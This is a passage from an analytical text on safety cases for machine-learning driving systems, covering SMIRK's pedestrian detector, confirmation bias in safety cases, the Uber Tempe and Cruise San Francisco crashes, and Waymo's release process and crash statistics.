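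| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male road worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Most of the boy's misses occurred more than 80 metres away, outside the required range, while the road worker's occurred close to the car. His clothing is the most likely explanation, because the monitor was trained on three characters in casual or business dress, but the published figures do not prove this.

The three characters went through identical scenarios, so each should account for about 29,000 of the 87,000 pictures of pedestrians within 50 metres. On that estimate, SMIRK with the monitor missed the road worker in about 9% of his close-range pictures, which is above the 7% limit. SMIRK meets the limit only because the miss rate is averaged over all three characters. The road worker's result is hard to reconcile with the requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

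Borg and colleagues examined children separately as the most difficult group and found a close-range miss rate of 0.81%. They do not discuss road workers, who have the least choice of any stakeholder about being near traffic. Because SMIRK keeps ignoring an object once it has rejected it, one bad image can leave a road worker unprotected for the whole encounter.

The system tests include too few encounters with the road worker to settle this. He appeared in four of the 25 scenarios and in their four randomised copies, and SMIRK braked each time. If the monitor prevented braking in 9% of his encounters, SMIRK would still brake in all eight tests almost half the time.

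### One branch of the argument

A safety case has to connect such results to a claim about safety. The SMIRK developers drew their safety case in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), a diagram format with a box for each claim (called a goal), each strategy for supporting a claim, and each piece of evidence (called a solution). Other boxes hold context, assumptions and justifications. AMLAS supplies a GSN template for each stage, and the developers fill in the details. The argument in the verification branch is as follows.

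- Claim: the detector meets its safety requirements.
  - Strategy: argue from tests. Justification: methods of formal proof are not mature enough for a network as complex as YOLOv5.
    - Claim: the detector meets the requirements on the verification data.
      - Claim: the test results are within the limits. Evidence: the verification results.
      - Claim: the data are sufficient to check what the requirements are meant to achieve. Evidence: the verification log.
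      - Claim: the test platform represents the platform on which the system will operate. Evidence: the verification log.
  - Claim: the people who verified the detector did not develop it. Evidence: the verification log.

This layout helps a critic find the weak points in the argument. The claim about the platform is easy to support for SMIRK because it operates in the simulator. For a real car, it would probably be the hardest claim in the branch to support. The claim that the data are sufficient depends on three characters, however many pictures there are of each.

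GSN does not show whether the evidence is good enough. The closing arguments for SMIRK's six stages mostly list the relevant documents, with little reasoning about why those documents suffice. Chen and colleagues describe this as a general limitation of the notation, and add that developers sometimes draw the diagrams to record decisions they have already made.

### How far the evidence reaches

Even with a perfect argument, SMIRK's results would apply only to its simulated road. The scenery hardly varies apart from moving clouds. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and every other object has a simple spherical one. The only objects SMIRK could mistake for pedestrians are five geometric shapes, so the tests contain no deer, road signs or shadows. In earlier work, Borg and colleagues also found that very similar scenarios could produce considerably different results in two simulators.

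They chose these limits to make a complete safety case feasible in a two-year project, and the case was still large. Each extension of the domain would make it larger. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, consider cars that also accept instructions in ordinary language, which required new argument templates for rejecting a dangerous instruction, such as reversing towards a pedestrian, and for carrying out a safe one. Their example also runs in a simulator.

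The list of hazards also cannot be final before a system is in use. Paterson and colleagues report that a new hazard emerged when a prostate cancer tool assessed with AMLAS was deployed. The tool could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team re-examined the original hazard analysis. SMIRK has not been deployed, so any similar gap in its hazard analysis could not have been found this way.

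The project's industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the published material largely conceals who contributed what. This reluctance is a practical obstacle to open safety cases, and companies with a product to sell would have more reason to be cautious.

### Looking for support rather than refutation

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that their writers are prone to confirmation bias. They set out to show that a system is safe, so they look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

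On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the accident, writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, which the review called "a lamentable job from start to finish", as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts. The safety case contained many errors, missed the main dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise.

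Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases in several papers, including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). One of her main objections is confirmation bias. She has also suggested that regulators end up thinking like the people who present evidence to them, when they should act as adversaries. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writing that research has shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case without this bias.

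The Nimrod accident is weaker evidence against safety cases than their critics suggest. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* presents the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But in a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave said the deeper causes lay in organisation and management. He wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them, and according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, he recommended shorter documents, written in-house and renamed "risk cases". Britain's armed forces still use safety cases for aircraft, and the Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a manual for their writers, has a chapter on the pitfalls he identified.

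SMIRK is a milder example because the developers reported the road worker's result openly in the published tables. They compared the overall figures with the limits, found that the figures passed, and looked more closely only at the group they already expected to be difficult.

### Do the remedies work?

One reply is that independent reviewers catch what authors overlook. In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if confirmation bias was such a big problem, engineers who approve civil aircraft on the regulator's behalf did not suffer badly from it. A later message on the same list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies submit the same evidence for the same equipment under both systems. Its writer saw no systematic bias among assessors of safety cases.

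These are experienced people's impressions rather than measurements. The comparison is also weaker since the 737 MAX, whose hazard assessment relied on an optimistic assumption that reviewers accepted. This suggests that the bias affects safety assessment in general, which makes it less of an objection to safety cases in particular but gives little reason to trust independent review. SMIRK had a separate verification team, and its developers submitted the safety case for peer review.

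Another reply is to make the search for objections part of the method, as Bloomfield and Rushby do in *Assurance 2.0*. Safety case writers add *defeaters* to the diagram, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. They must either refute each defeater with evidence or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. They must also justify each step from evidence to claim. The aim is a case so thorough that no credible new information would overturn it.

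For SMIRK, the claim might be that the detector identifies pedestrians whatever their appearance. A defeater would be that the monitor rejects people whose clothes differ from those in the training pictures. To refute it, the team would have to compare results with and without the monitor for each character, and that comparison would show the road worker's 2,600 misses clearly. They could then retrain the monitor with more kinds of clothing, or state that SMIRK protects road workers less well.

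However, someone has to think of the defeater first, and a safety case's authors are the least likely to do so. Chen and colleagues, who support Assurance 2.0, still count confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among its limitations. They propose checking each phase of development under six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and environment. Such a checklist helps developers avoid overlooking a topic. It would have helped less with SMIRK, whose developers had measured performance for each character but did not follow up on the result.

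Some researchers would go further and calculate a numerical confidence in the conclusion. A NASA review of these proposals, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually supported their technique with one example that produced a plausible answer, instead of an experiment or a historical study.

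There is also little evidence that safety cases in general are effective. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies that found a lack of evidence for their effectiveness as a regulatory tool. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) adds that little was known even about what safety experts thought of them. This does not show that safety cases fail, and the alternatives have rarely been tested in controlled studies either.

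The remedies would not be very difficult to test. Researchers could plant known flaws in a safety case, give it to several groups of reviewers, ask half the groups to write defeaters, and count how many flaws each group finds. SMIRK would be a good subject because all the evidence is public, and the road worker's result could serve as an existing flaw.

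## Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023: two automated-car accidents

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Unlike SMIRK, both cars drove on public roads, among people who had no say in their deployment. Each car had detected the pedestrian several seconds before hitting her. Investigators reconstructed the events to within fractions of a second, so we can ask whether a hazard analysis could have listed each cause beforehand.

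### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of changing labels

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automated driving system, which used lidar (laser ranging), radar and cameras. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 pm, the car was travelling at about 45 mph when a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no pedestrian crossing.

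According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane. But whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

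| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
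| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, collision imminent |

The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a series of new objects that stood still or travelled along the next lane. Extending a straight line through her past positions would probably have predicted the collision. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software was not designed to assume that pedestrians away from crossings had the goal of crossing the road.

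### Why the car did not brake

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration greater than 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, without sounding an alert, while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, much like SMIRK's ghost braking. After the delay, the software braked up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

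A rough calculation (not the NTSB's) suggests that the slow build-up of braking force was a problem as well as the delay. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had started braking at once, but within its limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph, and she would have had slightly longer to get clear.

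The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the automated system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down a great deal.

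That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It also cited research showing that people monitor automation very poorly and detect failures less reliably when failures are rare. Until autumn 2017, a second person had sat in the passenger seat and recorded events on a laptop. After a tablet made the recording simpler, Uber removed that person, which allowed it to run more cars.

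Each of these decisions had a reason, but left more to the operator. In a fault tree, the collision should have required several independent protections to fail at once, but by March 2018 most of the branches depended on one operator paying attention. Boeing had likewise relied on pilots to correct MCAS.

### What a hazard analysis could have listed

| Cause in Tempe | Could an analysis have listed it? | Information available before the crash |
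|---|---|---|
| The software never recognised the pedestrian | Yes as a type of error, but not the exact sequence of labels | Developers expect such errors in an unfinished system |
| A change of class erased her past positions | Yes | It was a design rule |
| The design did not expect people to cross away from crossings | Yes | Operators trained with dummies that did so, and routinely met such pedestrians |
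| The software delayed braking and did not brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact | Yes | Uber chose this deliberately |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Yes | Uber chose this deliberately |
| The operator was distracted | Yes | Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in under a year |

An FMEA of the classifier would have covered the effects of wrong or unstable output, which Uber could have worked out from its own design. Uber's cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times, so its engineers had plenty of material to list what pedestrians do there.

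Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with software that kept an object's history, allowed for people crossing anywhere and no longer delayed emergency braking. The Volvo system stayed on and a second operator returned. In a simulation of the accident, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself and already knew what had gone wrong, so the result is weak evidence about other accidents. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph.

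### Safety management systems

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and inadequate oversight of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It traced Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. The division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

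A hazard analysis does little good unless somebody has to repeat it after a change and can act on the result. A *safety management system* is the formal, organisation-wide arrangement for making that happen. It has four parts:

- **Safety policy** sets rules and responsibilities. Uber had rules on drug testing but enforced them only sporadically.
- **Safety risk management** looks for hazards and decides how to control them. When Uber removed the second operator, it should have asked what protection that person had provided.
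- **Safety assurance** checks whether the controls still work. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.
- **Safety promotion** covers training and communication. Uber's ban on phones was part of a larger booklet, and operators did not sign it separately.

Uber began to set up a safety management system after the Tempe crash and expected this to take four to five years. A company that has such a system can still overlook a serious hazard. GM assured investors in its annual report for 2022 that a safety management system supported Cruise's expansion.

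### San Francisco: struck, then dragged

After the San Francisco accident, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a state regulator, with much of Exponent's analysis redacted. Neither firm assessed Cruise's safety engineering. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two reports' timelines and drew safety lessons from them. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

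1. At 7.9 seconds before impact, a woman stepped into a crossing against the signal. A learned model predicted that she would leave the robotaxi's lane in time, and the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in it.
2. At 4.7 seconds before, she stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Her predicted path already conflicted with that of a Nissan in that lane, but the software considered only collisions that would involve the robotaxi.
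3. At 2.9 seconds before, the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her towards the robotaxi. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. The Nissan's driver fled.
4. At 0.25 seconds before, the robotaxi commanded its brakes. It hit her at 18.6 mph and a front wheel ran over her.
5. At 1.8 seconds after impact, the robotaxi came to a stop. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.
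6. At 8.8 seconds after, it stopped for good because a wheel was slipping, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Without this, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

The woman survived with severe injuries. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting her, since people need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. It also calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her completely if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. The software had 2.1 seconds if it reacted to the Nissan hitting her, but no time left if it waited until she was in its lane. This makes it hard to accept Exponent's statement that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan. Koopman adds that the robotaxi may have broken a California traffic rule by speeding up towards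 a person in a crossing.

### How pulling over became the hazard

A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a rear-end collision or block an ambulance. Designers of automated cars therefore program a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state that the car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Despite the name, its risk doesn't have to be minimal. Pulling over is usually a sensible way to reach this state, but it can drag a person who is under the car.

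The Cruise software's possible responses to a collision included making an emergency stop and pulling over, which meant moving to the outermost lane and stopping there. According to Exponent, the root cause of the dragging was that the software classified the impact as a side collision and pulled over. It had lost the pedestrian's exact position, partly because the car's own body blocked the lidar's view of the area close to the bumper. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not detect this because of an error in its map. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

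The car's decision to move depended on the tracking that had just failed. Perception is especially unreliable right after a collision, because the person struck is too close for some sensors and may be in a position missing from the training data. A camera on the left side showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them.

Cruise's software needed to locate the person, but classification mattered less than it had in Tempe. When choosing a response to a collision, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle like a pedestrian, so an unstable label would not have led the car to pull over.

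In STPA terms, "pull over" is an unsafe control action when a person is trapped under the car. A requirement could follow from this: after a possible collision with a person, the car shall not move until a check that does not rely on object tracking confirms that nobody is touching it or under it. A remote operator could do this check. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian land on the bonnet and hearing the bumps.

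*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation, or keeping a safety driver in the car, could have prevented the dragging. In this accident the wait would have been short. In others the connection might fail and the car might block traffic, but collisions with people should be rare enough for a city to tolerate these blockages.

### Bystanders, fire crews and regulators

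Neither pedestrian had agreed to take part in a trial of automated driving. Both were breaking traffic rules, which matters for deciding who was at fault, but a hazard analysis has to assume that people will break them. In Tempe, decorative brick paving on the central reservation next to the crash site looked like a path. The city later counted 66 pedestrians in a day on that stretch of road, although a concert nearby probably raised the number. An analyst who visited the route could have noticed the paving, which the city replaced with rocks after the crash.

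Firefighters, police officers and ambulance crews are stakeholders too. Koopman reports many incidents in which Cruise cars interfered with emergency responders, as well as a collision with a fire engine that injured a robotaxi passenger. After that collision, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to reduce its operations.

Emergency crews need automated cars to get out of their way, but they also need a car to stay still when someone is trapped under it. On 2 October, crews had to ask the remote staff, through the robotaxi, not to move it. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road by themselves. The public reports do not confirm this, but it is a plausible example of engineers meeting one of a stakeholder's needs at the expense of another. Koopman also found no sign that Cruise called the emergency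 services, and a bystander called them about two minutes after the crash.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. The company planned to show officials a 45-second video without explaining it. Quinn Emanuel found that internet problems probably prevented officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly, and that Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud. It found no proof that they intended to mislead regulators, but it did not interview the regulators. A poor connection also cannot explain why Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. According to Koopman, two senior employees had approved a draft of the first report that did not mention the dragging.

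The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped its driverless services nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. By January 2024, the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. GM had let Cruise run largely independently, but according to Fortune (2024), it then replaced nearly all of Cruise's management.

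Koopman argues that Cruise's incomplete disclosure, more than the crash itself, forced it to shut down its operations. Luu, in a commentary on the Quinn Emanuel report, writes that the behaviour it condemns is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones. If he is right, regulators should specify what a company must report after an accident rather than rely on it to volunteer bad news. Stanford CIS (2024) objected to Cruise's talk of "rebuilding" trust, because a company can be trusted without being trustworthy, and noted that Exponent was known for working with defendants.

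Oversight had been even weaker in Tempe. Arizona did not make developers apply for permission to test, so no authority had reviewed Uber's plan for dealing with distracted operators. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one by late 2019, while 62 had permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate the assessments. California's permits let the DMV take Cruise's cars off the road, but only after the accident.

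### Which causes lay in the learned components

The public reports do not always state which parts of the software the developers trained and which they wrote by hand, so the first row of this comparison is partly inferred.

| Where the cause lay | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Learned components | Unstable classification of the pedestrian | Confident prediction that she would clear the lane; unreliable tracking after the Nissan hit her |
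| Other software and data | Discarded history, delayed and limited braking | No check for collisions between other road users, wrong collision type, automatic pull-over, map error |
| Organisation | Volvo's braking switched off, one poorly supervised operator, no safety manager | No wait for remote staff, nobody in the car, incomplete disclosure |

The learned components made the kind of errors that the National Academies tell engineers to expect. The other software responded to those errors in ways that led to serious injuries, and the organisations had removed people who might have intervened. More accurate learned components would have helped in both cases. A stable classification would probably have let Uber's software predict the woman's path, and an accurate position would have changed Cruise's response. But the simplest remedies, such as keeping an object's history or waiting before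 moving, would not have required a better network.

According to Koopman, Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car. The accident therefore involved the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers.

### Were the accidents foreseeable?

Cruise employees called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and the chief executive described it as an extremely rare event. They were right about the details, since nobody would have written a test in which a Nissan hits a pedestrian, carries her on its bonnet and roof, and drops her in front of a robotaxi. Cruise also reported that this was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving.

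By the 3/*p* rule, five million miles without such an injury would support a claim that these injuries happen less than once every 1.7 million miles or so. But those miles provide almost no evidence about what the car does after hitting someone, because it would hardly ever have hit anyone. A good driving record makes it easier to forget this behaviour, which a developer has to examine through analysis and staged tests.

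The hazard is that the car moves while a person is underneath it. This could happen after a cyclist slips or a child falls off the kerb, so a hazard analysis also doesn't need to predict the Nissan. Cruise had programmed different responses for different collisions, so its engineers had evidently thought about what a car should do after one. They still needed to ask what would happen if the software misidentified the type of collision, which is a standard FMEA question. NHTSA's 2017 guidance had listed behaviour after a crash among 12 safety topics for developers, though with little detail.

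Having a robotaxi wait for a remote operator after a collision would be worthwhile even if people were very rarely trapped, because dragging a trapped person can kill and a short wait does little harm. The best defense of Cruise is that hazards look obvious in hindsight. A thorough analysis of a robotaxi could produce thousands of entries, and a competent team might have listed this hazard but ranked it low because it seemed so unlikely. Cruise may have done this, but the published reports do not include its hazard analysis.

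The evidence strongly suggests that the Tempe accident was foreseeable. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and it had dismissed nine operators for using their phones. Ordinary hazard analysis could have found the main hazards in both cases, but neither company could have used it to estimate how often its software would lose track of a pedestrian, because that requires data from the road.

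## Waymo: a safety case backed by road mileage

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo reports that these cars had driven 271.3 million miles in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. With this much mileage, Waymo can measure how often its cars hurt people, which hazard analysis cannot predict. Its case for safety therefore combines analysis and tests before each software release with crash statistics afterwards.

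### The claim and the three layers of hazard

The top claim of Waymo's safety case is "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 26262 defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a given context by society's moral standards. This definition contains no number, so Waymo has to choose its own. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo breaks the claim down into *acceptance criteria*, conditions that the remaining risk must meet, each with a target that Waymo can check.

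Waymo sorts hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards, such as a blind spot, come from the design of the vehicle and its sensors. Behavioural hazards, such as passing too close to a cyclist, come from the way the car drives. Operational hazards, such as an intruder getting into a car, come from running a service. A hazard in one layer can have a remedy in another. For example, Waymo could deal with a blind spot by moving a sensor, or by making the car slow down when something blocks its view.

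Behavioural criteria differ along five dimensions:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the Waymo car starts the conflict or responds to someone else's mistake
- whether the criterion concerns obeying traffic law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the system is working normally or has a fault
- whether the criterion applies to single events or to average rates

The grid helps the team find gaps. A test in which another driver cuts in front of a fully working Waymo car provides evidence about avoiding collisions as a responder, but not about obeying traffic law or driving with a broken sensor. Favarò and colleagues want criteria for both single events and averages, because an average can hide bad behaviour in one situation. For example, a car that rarely crashes could still repeatedly run the same stop sign.

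### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo puts a new release through a readiness review before it goes on the road. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria for this review, six of which concern how the car drives.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Results in conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver |
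| Predicted collisions | Collisions per million miles at each severity, from road data and simulation, compared with human rates |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving, compared with target rates |
| Traffic rules | Scores in test scenarios, and violations per mile or successes per encounter, compared with targets |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
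| High-severity events | How well the tests cover foreseeable situations that could cause severe injury, and how often new ones appear |

The other six cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, software bugs, unresolved risks and monitoring of the fleet.

The person responsible for each method reports on the release. A committee of senior leaders then drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board can approve a release with restrictions, such as excluding dense fog, starting with part of the fleet, or capping the number of miles. A cap limits the harm if the predictions turn out to be wrong, although it doesn't make any single mile safer.

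The board makes a qualitative judgement about the twelve results, with no formula to combine them. A single event has blocked a release in the past, but no criterion automatically overrides the others. Relying on judgement is probably unavoidable, since nobody knows how to add the risk of a hacked car to the risk of a missed cyclist. But it means that even an outsider who had all twelve results could not work out what the board would decide.

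### UL 4600 and the outside audits

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products, including driverless cars. It lists the subjects a safety case must address but lets developers choose their own sensors, software and training methods. Developers must argue, with evidence, that they have dealt with each subject. Some subjects go beyond driving; one clause, for example, covers hazards during refuelling, towing and maintenance. Waymo takes its definition of a safety case from UL 4600, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

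This approach suits learned components because it does not depend on tracing each requirement to a line of code. Its drawback is that it lets developers set the level of acceptable risk. UL 4600, as quoted by Favarò and colleagues, defines "acceptable" as sufficient to achieve the level of risk determined in the safety case, which the developer writes. Aircraft makers, by contrast, do not set their own limit on catastrophic failures.

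Waymo has brought in the German testing company TÜV SÜD to review parts of its work. Waymo (2024) announced a review of its programme for working with emergency responders, and Waymo (2025) announced audits of its safety case programme and its remote assistance. According to EVMagz, the safety case audit examined how Waymo develops and maintains the case, including its policies, management and practices. Such an audit can show that a company follows sound procedures, but it does not let the public judge whether the evidence for a particular release is good enough.

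Waymo also takes precautions against confirmation bias. The team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who develop and run the tests, and another reviewer checks for bias. All of these people work for Waymo, though. The company has not published the safety case or most of the targets, so outsiders cannot check the argument as they can with SMIRK.

### How many miles a fatality rate needs

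In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety on the road. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their human benchmark as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the 3/*p* rule requires

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

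Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, and that some claims would take hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate. At the time, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles.

Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but this does not settle the question, because the calculation assumes no deaths, whoever is at fault. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. The benchmark is also a national average that includes freeways, while Waymo's crash statistics cover city streets. Waymo advises against comparing its cars with the national average and says it does not yet have enough miles for a separate result on fatalities.

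Less severe crashes happen more often, so they give results much sooner. The table applies the same formula to the human crash rates that Waymo uses as benchmarks. The last column assumes 15 million miles a month, roughly the fleet's pace in the first half of 2026.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without such an event | Time for Waymo's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death (national rate) | 0.0109 | 275 million | 18 months |
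| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 4 weeks |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 4 days |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 2 days |

These times apply only if the software stays the same. If Waymo replaced its software every month, each release would last just long enough for a basic result on serious injuries but not for any result on deaths.

Waymo combines the miles from all its releases. It argues that splitting them would make the statistics too weak, and that researchers studying emergency braking also combine data from several manufacturers' systems. The combined figures show whether the service has reduced crashes so far. They also offer some indirect support for future releases, because a long series of good releases suggests that the review process works. But *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that a single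 update could still introduce a major safety problem. Mileage therefore cannot replace the review of each release.

### The crash record to June 2026

Waymo counts the crashes it must report to NHTSA. Its human benchmark uses police records and traffic volumes for passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same counties, weighted toward the areas where Waymo's cars drive most.

| Outcome | Waymo vehicles in crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
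|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

The percentages are Waymo's. The counts in the first three rows follow from its rounded figures, and the intervals come from a simple calculation that treats the human rates as exact. Waymo's own 95% intervals, which it shows in charts, should be similar because the human data cover billions of miles.

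The result for serious injuries is striking but depends on only three crashes. An earlier edition of Waymo's statistics, covering 170.7 million miles to December 2025, also implies three, so the next 100 million miles appear to have added none. Human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance. Reporting delays may explain part of the difference, because Waymo counts a serious injury only after it obtains the police report.

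Rear-end collisions account for 88 of the 183 injury crashes, and the reduction for them is only 48%. Waymo does not publish who was at fault. There were 9 head-on crashes with airbag deployments against an expected 13, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the area, including drunk and distracted ones and those in old cars. This is the right comparison for measuring Waymo's effect on overall road safety. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want a different comparison, but Waymo says no public data exist for it. An insurance study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly meets this need. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study covered 25.3 million miles and found 92%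 fewer injury claims than for all drivers, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent car models.

The benchmark also depends on how many human crashes go unreported. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police and raises the human rate to match. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The choice of city has a larger effect. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the human injury-crash rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

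Another objection is that Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, with nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies persuasively that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that deployments have fallen about as much as injuries.

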